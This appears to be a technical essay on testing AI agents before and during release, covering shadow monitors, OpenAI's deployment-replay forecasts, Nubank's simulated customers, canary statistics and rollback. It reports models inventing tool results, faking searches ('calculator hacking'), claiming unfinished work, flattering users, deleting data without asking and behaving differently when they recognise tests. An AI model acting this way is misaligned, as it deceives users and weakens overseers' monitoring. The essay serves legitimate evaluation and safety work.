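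The monitor applies five fixed rules to each text. If a rule flags a text, a language model judges it and must support the verdict with exact quotations from the text. On stored examples, the rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of the four sound texts, but missed all four failures of a new kind.

The first live run, on 29 June, produced a false alarm. A rule against repeated filler text fired on star ratings, which about ten of the system's sources repeat for good reason. Four stored texts had been too few to reveal this fault, which would have set off the alarm every day. Wu corrected the rule on 29 June, and the 26-day shadow period that Wu had registered in advance began the next day and passed without an alarm.

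By the same reasoning as the rule of three, and assuming that the days are independent, 26 clean days put the daily chance of an alarm below about 11% with 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 0.109

So the result is still compatible with an alarm every nine or ten days. The real bound is looser, because the monitor reads mostly the same sources every day.

Wu's promotion rule had three conditions. No recurring false alarm could remain unfixed, a quiet day had to cost almost nothing, and the monitor needed either one confirmed catch or a clean period. The last condition allows a monitor to be promoted without ever catching anything, and Wu's was. Wu argues that a silent monitor does no harm, that a single setting returns it to shadow mode, and that waiting indefinitely for a catch would be a bias of its own. This is reasonable for a program that only alerts a person. A refund agent starts paying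 people as soon as it is promoted, so it first needs evidence that it gets cases right.

Before the switch, Wu checked the mechanism and found two more faults. The program that started the monitor never loaded the setting for live mode, so the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode regardless of the setting. The monitor's tests had also been writing invented failures into the production records for about two months. A third fault appeared on the first live day, when reports listed the alarms as affecting quality scores, although the software added the alarms too late to affect them. Shadow mode couldn't have revealed this fault, because it disconnects the monitor's output from everything it is supposed to change. For the same reason, shadow mode couldn't reveal faults in the refund shop's payment connection.

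The monitor then raised no alarms on any of the 12 live days that Wu's analysis covers. Wu therefore reports its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined instead of claiming a perfect record. There may have been no faults to catch, or the monitor may have been unable to catch them. A later event suggests that the monitor can miss faults. On 18 August the system's operator noticed two faulty source labels in a nightly digest, and none of the five rules could have detected them.

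The paper is also slightly inconsistent about when Wu fixed the rules of analysis. The abstract places this before the live period began, but the body dates it to 31 July, five days after the first live day, though before Wu examined the data.

The study covers one monitor in one system. Wu built it, ran it and judged the results, and Anthropic's Claude helped write both the software and the paper. The study contains almost no evidence about how an agent that acts would perform in shadow mode, because a monitor only reads finished text and the problem of the unobserved path hardly arises. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues count evidence only for the component tested, and that rule fits here.

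### Published evidence on agents

There is little published work on agents themselves. Of the two systems in Zhao and colleagues' audit that could make changes, one was tested in a user study and the other in interactive simulations.

Advice is much easier to find. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists shadow tests as the fourth layer of agent testing, after tests of single components, their connections and whole tasks. At its more advanced levels, teams run a shadow test for every significant release and investigate each type of divergence. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for smaller companies. It says the method should expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations to staff, and corrections that employees have been making without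 telling anyone. Neither source reports results from an agent tested this way.

Companies may well run such tests and keep the results private. The missing evidence is a comparison of what clerks concluded about each candidate agent in shadow mode with what happened after its release. A company that keeps both records for each release could learn after a year or two how far to trust its shadow results.

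## Replaying and simulating production before release

OpenAI and Nubank have both compared how their candidate systems behaved before release with what happened afterwards. OpenAI replayed real conversations up to a certain point and had the candidate write the next reply. Nubank had its candidates hold whole conversations with simulated customers. Neither method involves live cases, so a team can use either one before shadow mode and repeat it after every edit.

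### Regenerating the next reply

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps.

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. The part they keep is the opening, and it can contain several turns.
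2. **Regenerate.** The candidate writes the next reply in an environment that imitates production.
3. **Audit.** An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. **Freeze and forecast.** The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix a grading prompt for each. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast for live use.
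5. **Check.** After the release, the same graders go through real conversations with the new model.

In the kettle case, an opening might end when the customer agrees at step 4, and the candidate would have to write the refund call. Freezing the graders matters because a team could otherwise adjust them after release and move the observed rate towards its forecast.

The method stops after one reply because the user's next recorded message was a response to a different model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating further turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That finding may not hold for a refund agent, whose errors often cause harm several steps later.

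The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were kinds of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it had not done.

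### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a team first wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", real prompts that drew bad replies from earlier models. These prompts covered nine kinds of content, so there were 27 comparisons across three releases.

In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). For the 14 smaller changes, the challenging prompts were slightly ahead, with nine right to the simulation's eight. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The key points of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* give the 92% without mentioning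 that it covers only the larger changes.

Two details further weaken the 92% result. The challenging prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so the forecast based on them was no change in extremism for all three releases, which counted as three misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers made forecasts without knowing the outcomes. The simulation was right in all four and the challenging prompts in two, which is encouraging, but four cases are a very small sample.

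### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of actual rates was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

But some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

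Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter test in advance, in which the simulation had to beat this assumption of no change. If a behaviour occurs in K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's loss is

−( K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p) ) / N

which is smaller the more probable the forecast made the observed result. The simulation had the smaller loss for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly larger, so it showed no overall gain. It did better where rates had moved by a factor of at least 1.5 (eight of 11) and worse where they had not (three of nine).

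| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

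The first row is the method's best result, because it predicted a threefold rise that the old rate could not have suggested. The worst result is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. If an agent handled 20,000 cases a day, with at most one such reply per case, its developers would expect one about every three days and get seven a day.

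The loss gives more weight to common behaviours, so the fourth row, with an error of only 2.5 times, worsened the simulation's average more than calculator hacking did. Without that row, the simulation would have shown an overall gain. The conclusion of "no overall gain" therefore depends heavily on one behaviour, as the opposite conclusion would have.

The final GPT-5.4 forecasts also came too late to inform the March release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. In its post, OpenAI calls the forecasts pre-registered and doesn't mention the update.

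The dates matter because the results changed with each version. The forecasts from before the release did not clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13, the chance of an advantage at least that large if the methods were equally good), but the April forecasts did (p = 0.006). The researchers then found a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised p to 0.047. Because they had seen the outcomes by then, they don't treat this figure as confirmation. They also fixed a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates. Before that fix, the simulation had been ahead of the no-change assumption on average, though not significantly.

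### Changed openings and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because users' conversations changed or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again, after its release, on openings from its own conversations. Let r(X) be the rate of a behaviour when model X is live, and r(X→Y) the rate when X answers openings taken from conversations with model Y. Then

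r(X→Y) / r(X) = ( r(X→Y) / r(X→X) ) × ( r(X→X) / r(X) )

The left side is the forecast's total error. In the first factor on the right, only the openings differ. In the second, the model and the source of the openings are the same, so the remaining difference comes from the environment or chance. The factors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was faithful.

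For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the cause was the software that sampled replies from the model, which differed from the software used in production. They have since fixed this, but their data end with GPT-5.4, so we can't tell from them how much the fix helped.

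This is reassuring if distribution shift is the main worry, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. The result holds only for the modest changes between these releases. A product with new tools would attract requests that don't appear in old conversations.

Openings also become outdated quickly. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed system prompts during those periods, so users may not have caused the variation, but Williams and colleagues still suggest using openings from the most recent weeks.

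The first factor is unknown before release because the candidate has no conversations of its own. Engineers can estimate the second for the incumbent by replaying it on its own logs and comparing the result with its known live rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes such a check and reports "sometimes significant biases". The refund shop could do the same. If its incumbent pays the wrong amount in 30 of 100,000 real cases but only 10 of 100,000 replayed ones, the replay misses two thirds of these errors, and the engineers should expect it to miss some of the candidate's too.

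### New and rare failures

The audit in step 3 has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later ran it on a simulated GPT-5.1 release. They already knew the behaviour was there, and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the audit always catches a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, this rules out new kinds more frequent than about one in 35,000.

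OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If the refund agent sends two messages per case, it would make an error of that frequency once every five days. Simulating more replies would lower the limit, but slowly. A million replies would have only a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling the openings most likely to lead to failures and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is importance weighting again.

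### Simulated tools for coding agents

Chat replies need few tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files and services that have since changed. The researchers couldn't recreate all of those files and services, and they couldn't connect an unreleased model to live systems either, because it might do the damage they were trying to forecast. Instead, they had a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

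They tested this on about 120,000 work sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used a coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. The tool simulator had four aids:

- The original session. An identical call could receive its original answer, including any failure of a service at the time.
- The code as it stood at that moment, in an isolated copy where the simulator could run commands that needed no outside connection.
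- A searchable collection of calls and answers from other sessions, which showed what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers gave another GPT-5.4 model the shared opening and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulation used none of the aids, and in 49.5% when the simulation used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

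The figure shows that one judge couldn't tell the two apart, which is weaker evidence than showing that the simulated tools answered correctly. The judge and the simulator were the same model, so they may have the same weaknesses. An average over pairs also reveals little about rare answers, such as the payment timeout in the kettle case. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions provides more useful evidence. In that test, the simulation gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

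OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, a difference too large to be chance.

The meaning of the fall is less certain because the monitor judged the models largely by their written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's. Some of the fall could come from poorer detection. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier test. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of pairs. It is unclear why the simulation was less convincing, because the candidate, the judge and the tasks had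 all changed.

### Recognising a test

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than hand-written ones, which is an advantage if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it to sort them into real use and evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from production. Many of the misclassified production transcripts came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations, almost the same as for real ones.

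The comparison is somewhat unfair to traditional tests. They included coding tasks and exam questions, and the model relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. No group consisted of ordinary chat. A model that can spot a test when asked also doesn't necessarily think about it while working. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on alignment tests, which look for deception and similar behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in production.

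The advantage shrinks when the tools are simulated. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable because several models produced the original sessions, but Sol's rate on the same simulated tasks was only 2.8%. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. This filter only removes cases where a model wrote down its suspicion, so it would miss any unstated suspicion.

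The shop could cheaply run the sorting test on its own suite. If a model can tell the 500 test tasks from live cases, its explanations will probably show what makes the test tasks artificial, such as customers who always give a complete order number.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Only OpenAI has access to its logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the method by repeating it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With the public data, the method correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

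Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where such data fails. WildChat conversations are short, and about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages. Forecasts were much worse for the six behaviours closest to agents' work, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these at about 37 times those for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times over a group of eight behaviours that includes all six, so the direction of the difference is safer to cite than its size. Public chat logs are still a poor substitute for production data in forecasting agent behaviours, which the shop would most need to forecast.

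### Nubank's simulated customers

A new agent has no logs to replay, and a replay that stops after one reply can't show whether the customer got what she wanted. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank generates whole conversations instead. Nubank uses Snowglobe, software from Guardrails AI, two of whose employees co-wrote the paper.

1. A planning model reads a description of the agent and its tools, and past conversations if the bank supplies them. It divides the planned conversations among use cases and styles of customer.
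2. For each conversation, it creates a persona with a goal, a way of writing and some personal data.
3. The persona writes a message, reads the agent's reply and responds to it, so the conversation follows the candidate's own choices.
4. When the agent calls a tool, the model that plays the persona also invents the tool's answer. The answer must have the right format and agree with earlier answers.
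5. The conversation ends when the persona has reached its goal, when the goal looks out of reach, or at a fixed limit.

In the kettle case, the persona would be a customer who had bought a €38 kettle with a cracked lid, and the order lookup would return the same facts. No database supplies the answers, so if the agent asked for a refund on an order that doesn't exist, the result would depend on the persona model's version of the shop's rules.

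Nubank checked the simulation on four versions of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. All four versions had served real customers. For each version, a language model graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations on five yes-or-no criteria.

| Version | Average failure score, real | Average failure score, simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 |
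| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 |

The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between the columns is 0.74. Alcobaça and colleagues call this high, but with only four points, unrelated, normally distributed scores would produce a correlation of at least 0.74 about 13% of the time. More conversations wouldn't help, because the evidence would still be four versions of one agent. A simpler simulator without Snowglobe's planning did worse, with a correlation of −0.09, though the same team built both.

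The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words in six messages compared with 19 words in three. A quarter of real conversations had only one customer message, while a quarter of simulated ones reached the limit of eight. An agent that can't handle a terse first message could therefore do well in the simulation and badly in the app. Seven of the bank's experts read 100 conversations without knowing which were real and which were simulated, and classified 77 correctly. They saw no tool calls, and they knew that version of the agent well.

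### From the simulator to live customers

Before each round, Nubank's engineers state what a change should improve and what result would justify a live test. They then run the current version and the candidate with the same simulator settings and compare the scores, which they don't use as forecasts.

Nubank used this method to develop a successor that handles more kinds of card request. Its first version handed customers to human staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three of the next four versions were worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and the last reached 16.0%. If the simulator was right about the three worse versions, the method's clearest benefit was keeping them away from customers. Nubank didn't test them live, so the simulator's results for them are unconfirmed.

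The version with 16.0% went into an A/B test against the old card-delivery agent. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points. The satisfaction score, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who wouldn't, rose by 36.7 points. These are large gains for real customers, but they don't confirm the simulator's prediction that unnecessary transfers would fall by 6.4 points. That prediction was for the change from the first version of the new agent to the last, while the A/B test compared the last version with a different agent that did less.

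The second live test comes closer. Nubank wanted to replace the agent's model, GPT-5.2, with one whose parameters are public. It screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The results were mixed.

| Failures in simulation | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting the necessary details | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Valid card reissue | 25.2% | 25.4% |
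| Retrieving the card's status | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

Scoring the criteria separately revealed the serious weakness in the third row. An average of the four would have hidden it and favoured GPT-5.2 only slightly, 17.2% to 20.9%. The engineers revised the prompt to reduce the weakness, then ran an A/B test against the incumbent. Completion without human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, satisfaction didn't change significantly, and the slowest replies became about 25% faster. These results support the choice, although the prompt changed between the evaluation in the table and the live test, and none of the rejected configurations was tested live.

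Alcobaça and colleagues also credit simulation with much faster development, which took 21.2 days per version for the old agent and 4.4 for the new one. But the new agent started from the old one's prompts and tools, so the team would probably have worked faster even without simulation.

### What each method holds fixed

| | OpenAI's replay | Nubank's simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real material | The conversation up to a user's message, and for coding tasks the files as they stood | The agent's instructions and tool definitions, with past conversations as an optional guide |
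| What models generate | The next turn, and tool results in the coding version | Every customer message and the results of tools that change something |
| What stays the same for each candidate | The openings and the graders | The simulator's settings, the mix of use cases and the graders |
| What remains untested | How users respond to the new turn, and effects on real systems | How real customers write and react, and the bank's back-end systems, their delays and stored data |

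A replay gives a better estimate than a simulation of how often something happens, because its openings come from real users in their real proportions. A simulated customer can respond to the candidate in conversations that never took place, but how often something happens in them depends partly on the simulator. If the shop finds in simulation that a candidate gives up after a customer's second objection, it should check its logs to see how many customers object twice.

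Like shadow mode, neither method would reveal the double refund in the kettle case, because the refund call never reaches a real payment system. To find the fault, the engineers would have to connect the agent to a test copy of the payment system, delay its confirmation, and count the refunds that reach the customer's card.

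## Releasing to a small share of live cases

In a canary release, the candidate's refund calls reach the real payment system, with whatever delays occur that day. A test copy of that system exposes the double refund only if the engineers think to delay its confirmation. Customers also reply to the candidate's own messages, and later outcomes, such as a disputed payment or the return of a working kettle, result from what the candidate did. Because the cases are live, the candidate's mistakes also affect real people.

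Some mistakes stay hidden even then. A customer who receives €76 instead of €38 has little reason to complain, so the shop has to compare its payment records with its orders to find the error.

### Random assignment and the comparison group

If the shop gave the candidate the first 200 cases each morning, a difference in failure rates could come from the customers, because people who write at 7 a.m. may have different problems from people who write at night. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix treats a canary as a controlled experiment. Netflix assigns one random group of users to the new version and another to a copy of the old one, so a difference too large for chance must come from the version. The A/B tests that Alcobaça and colleagues report from Nubank follow the same logic.

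The shop should assign each customer, rather than each case, to a version. If the woman with the kettle writes again tomorrow, she should get the same version, because otherwise the shop can't tell which version caused the second contact.

A small canary can mispredict full operation even when cases are assigned to it at random. In the earlier example, false claims rose as customers learned that the agent didn't ask for photos. If only one customer in 100 deals with that agent, few will learn this, and the canary will underestimate the false claims at full release.

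A one-week canary will also miss most disputed payments if banks take six weeks to report them. The shop needs to record which version handled each case and keep following the canary's cases after the test ends.

### What 1% of traffic can detect

One per cent of traffic is 200 cases a day, or 1,400 a week. If a severe failure strikes once in 5,000 cases, the chance that it appears in the first week is

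1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,400 ≈ 24%

At full release, the same failure would occur about four times a day.

| Share of traffic | Cases in the first week | Expected severe failures | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,400 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 5% | 7,000 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 10% | 14,000 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 100% | 140,000 | 28 | Almost 100% |

The shop would have to run the 1% canary for 75 days to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once. By the rule of three, a week without a severe failure in the canary is still consistent with up to about 43 a day at full release. The shop therefore has to widen the canary in steps and monitor each one. At the first step, the small share mainly limits how many people a bad candidate can hurt.

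Common failures are much easier to catch. A fault that affects one case in 20 will almost certainly appear on the first day. A week is about long enough to rule out a moderate decline in overall quality. If the incumbent fails in 10% of cases and the candidate is equally good, a single check after 1,400 cases has about an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the candidate's failure rate is at most 2 percentage points higher.

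### Repeated looks and stopping rules

That calculation assumes a single test, but the engineers will want to check every day so that they can stop a bad candidate early. Each extra check increases the chance of mistaking random variation for a fault. If two versions are equally good, one test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time, while ten evenly spaced tests on the accumulating data raise at least one about 19% of the time. Ten tests on separate data would raise that figure to 40%, but here each test shares most of its data with the one before. Repeated checks for improvement have the same problem, because a team that stops at the first favourable result will often release a candidate that is no better.

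Lindon and colleagues had seen Netflix developers test repeatedly in this way. They simulated 100 canaries with no difference between the versions and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 canaries. A sequential test, designed for continuous checking, raised none.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the planned looks. With seven daily looks, each test would use a level of about 0.7%. Netflix instead uses error margins that hold at every sample size at once. Suppose the shop estimates the share of refunds that take longer than any given time. With *n* cases and an accepted error chance α, the two margins are

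single look: √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

any number of looks: 0.85 × √( ( ln ln(e·n) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α) ) / n )

For 1,400 cases and α = 0.05, the margins are 3.6 and 7.3 percentage points. Being able to look at the results at any time doubles the margin, so the shop needs about four times as many cases for the same precision.

Netflix can do this because it has so much traffic. In one canary, the sequential test detected slower starts to playback after about 65 seconds, and in another it detected failed starts after 11 seconds. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The refund canary receives one case every seven minutes, so its engineers could not get an answer that quickly with any statistical method.

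A canary also needs a way to end when nothing is wrong. Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, under which the test ends once any remaining difference is almost certainly smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance. The shop could write its rules like this:

| What the shop observes | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| One confirmed payment to the wrong person | Returns all cases to the incumbent at once and investigates |
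| A failure rate above the comparison group's at a daily look, by the corrected test | Returns all cases to the incumbent |
| 95% confidence, after correction, that the failure rate is at most 2 points above the comparison group's | Widens the canary to 5% |
| None of these within eight weeks | Ends the canary and keeps the incumbent |

The first rule deliberately makes no allowance for chance, so it will sometimes stop a good candidate. If the incumbent also pays the wrong person once in 5,000 cases, the rule has a 24% chance of stopping an equally good candidate in its first week. The shop can accept this because a pause to investigate does much less harm than four wrong payments a day.

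*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and online services, recommends specifying the limits, the data used to detect a breach, the rollback action and the allowed response time. The response time matters more as the canary grows, because in 15 minutes the candidate handles two cases at 1% of traffic and about 200 at full release.

### What rollback can't undo

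In a rollback, the harness sends cases to the incumbent again. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) points out that restoring an earlier configuration doesn't reverse what the agent has already done outside the system. The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken €45, but it can't recall a message that gave her another customer's address. The incumbent also takes over the candidate's unfinished conversations, including any promises in them.

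Before the canary starts, the shop can make more actions reversible. If it holds every refund for an hour before paying, a rollback can cancel the refunds from the last hour, which covers about eight cases at 1% of traffic. Customers then wait an hour longer for their money.

Engineers also need to check the actual outcome. In their survey of service agents, Zhao and colleagues warn that a success message from a tool doesn't prove that a service has recovered. They would trigger a rollback when checks on the service's condition fail. For the refund agent, a program could confirm after each payment that the total refunded for an item doesn't exceed its price.

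A check of the final state can still miss harm done along the way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes this danger for changes to networks. Suppose the agent refunds the whole €83 order by mistake, then charges the customer €45 to correct the error. The records end up correct, but the charge may reach her account days before the refund and leave her overdrawn.

### A small share of cases or a small range of actions

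A canary limits how many cases the candidate handles, and the shop can separately limit what the candidate may do in each one. With one refund per case, a 1% canary with refunds of up to €500 puts at most €100,000 a day at risk, the same as full traffic with a limit of €5 per refund. The 1% canary tests the whole job on few customers, so it can reveal a problem with large refunds but will probably miss rare errors. Full traffic with the €5 limit would reveal rare errors quickly, but only among small refunds.

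A small share also does not protect against actions whose effects extend beyond one case. If the candidate had a tool that changed product prices, a single canary case could affect every customer.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company T-Tech whose range of actions grew in stages.

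1. The company logged how its staff handled support cases and trained a model on the logs.
2. The model proposed actions, and staff accepted or corrected the important ones.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the critic, on those decisions. The system now carries out an important action by itself only if the critic's score is above a threshold, and otherwise hands control to a person. The threshold is set so that staff would accept, for example, 90% of the approved actions.

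Staff accepted 92% of proposed chat transfers and 87% of proposed clicks, but only 51% of proposed messages. A release can account for this difference by limiting which actions the system takes alone, not just its share of cases. If quality falls for one topic, rollback can be limited to that topic, with staff again approving the system's actions there.

Borovkov and colleagues then compared the system with ordinary human work in a randomised test, with about 15,500 customers in each group over seven days. Staff time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, or 39%, and the system completed 45% of sessions without staff. Blind ratings showed no significant difference in the correctness of the results, although this alone doesn't rule out a small decline. A further test compared full automation with a version in which staff confirmed the final step. The paper reports a 25% saving in staff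 time, but its figures of 188 and 150 seconds give 20%.

The paper also describes the limits inconsistently. In its description of the method, the system can send messages that the critic has approved, but the ethics statement requires a human to approve messages. So it is unclear how much freedom the system had when it produced these results.

Measuring outcomes in production may be possible only when an agent works within narrow limits. In the wider literature on service operations, Zhao and colleagues found only one system with controlled evidence of better results in production. That system, Narya, chooses preventive actions from a restricted set, and its evaluation lasted fifteen months. They explain that such evidence is scarce because an agent's actions expose production to the errors that researchers want to measure.

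### An agent release at Airbnb

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Airbnb's support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month, including ones about cancellations and refunds. In the old version, a single model chose the action and wrote the reply. In the new one, a large model chooses tools and actions, and a smaller model writes the reply.

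Airbnb first ran the new version in shadow mode, then in an A/B test on a small share of traffic. The fixed release limits included at most 1% bad responses, at least 90% correct responses, and at least 90% of replies within ten seconds. In a shadow sample of about 1,000 turns, 91.7% of the new version's replies were correct, compared with 92.6% of the old version's. That difference could be due to chance, but it shows how a new version can pass a fixed limit while performing slightly worse than the old one.

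| Measure in the A/B test | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hard" escalations to staff, share of responses | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| "Soft" escalations, share of responses | 9.56% | 2.49% |

The drop in escalations matched what Airbnb had seen in shadow mode. Few published cases compare an agent's shadow results with live use, and this one covers only one release. The volume of cases handed to staff stayed about the same, so the lower escalation rates did not clearly save any work.

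The share of users who solved their problem themselves rose by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. Airbnb calls this result directional, and the interval includes a small loss. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many conversations. The release also changed the prompts, training and computer systems, so the test measures the combined effect of all the changes, not the effect of the split between two models alone.

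### A favourable test and a withdrawn update

OpenAI's live test of an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, measured the wrong thing, so more traffic wouldn't have helped. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and later rolled it back. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

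OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that offline tests generally looked good and that users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user results. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers get worse. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The refund shop could make the same mistake, since an agent that pays every claim will have very satisfied customers. The shop also needs a measure that doesn't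 depend on customers' approval, such as the share of refunds that it actually owed.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt in response to early use and feedback. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases.

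### Faults too small or scattered to notice

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that serve its Claude models. Anthropic deployed changes to small canary groups first, but the faults still reached users in August 2025.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. | Corrected routing from 4 September |
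| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code. | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 August | An error in choosing the next token degraded Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models. | Rollbacks from 4 September |

Users had been reporting worse answers since early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't tell these reports apart from the usual complaints. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

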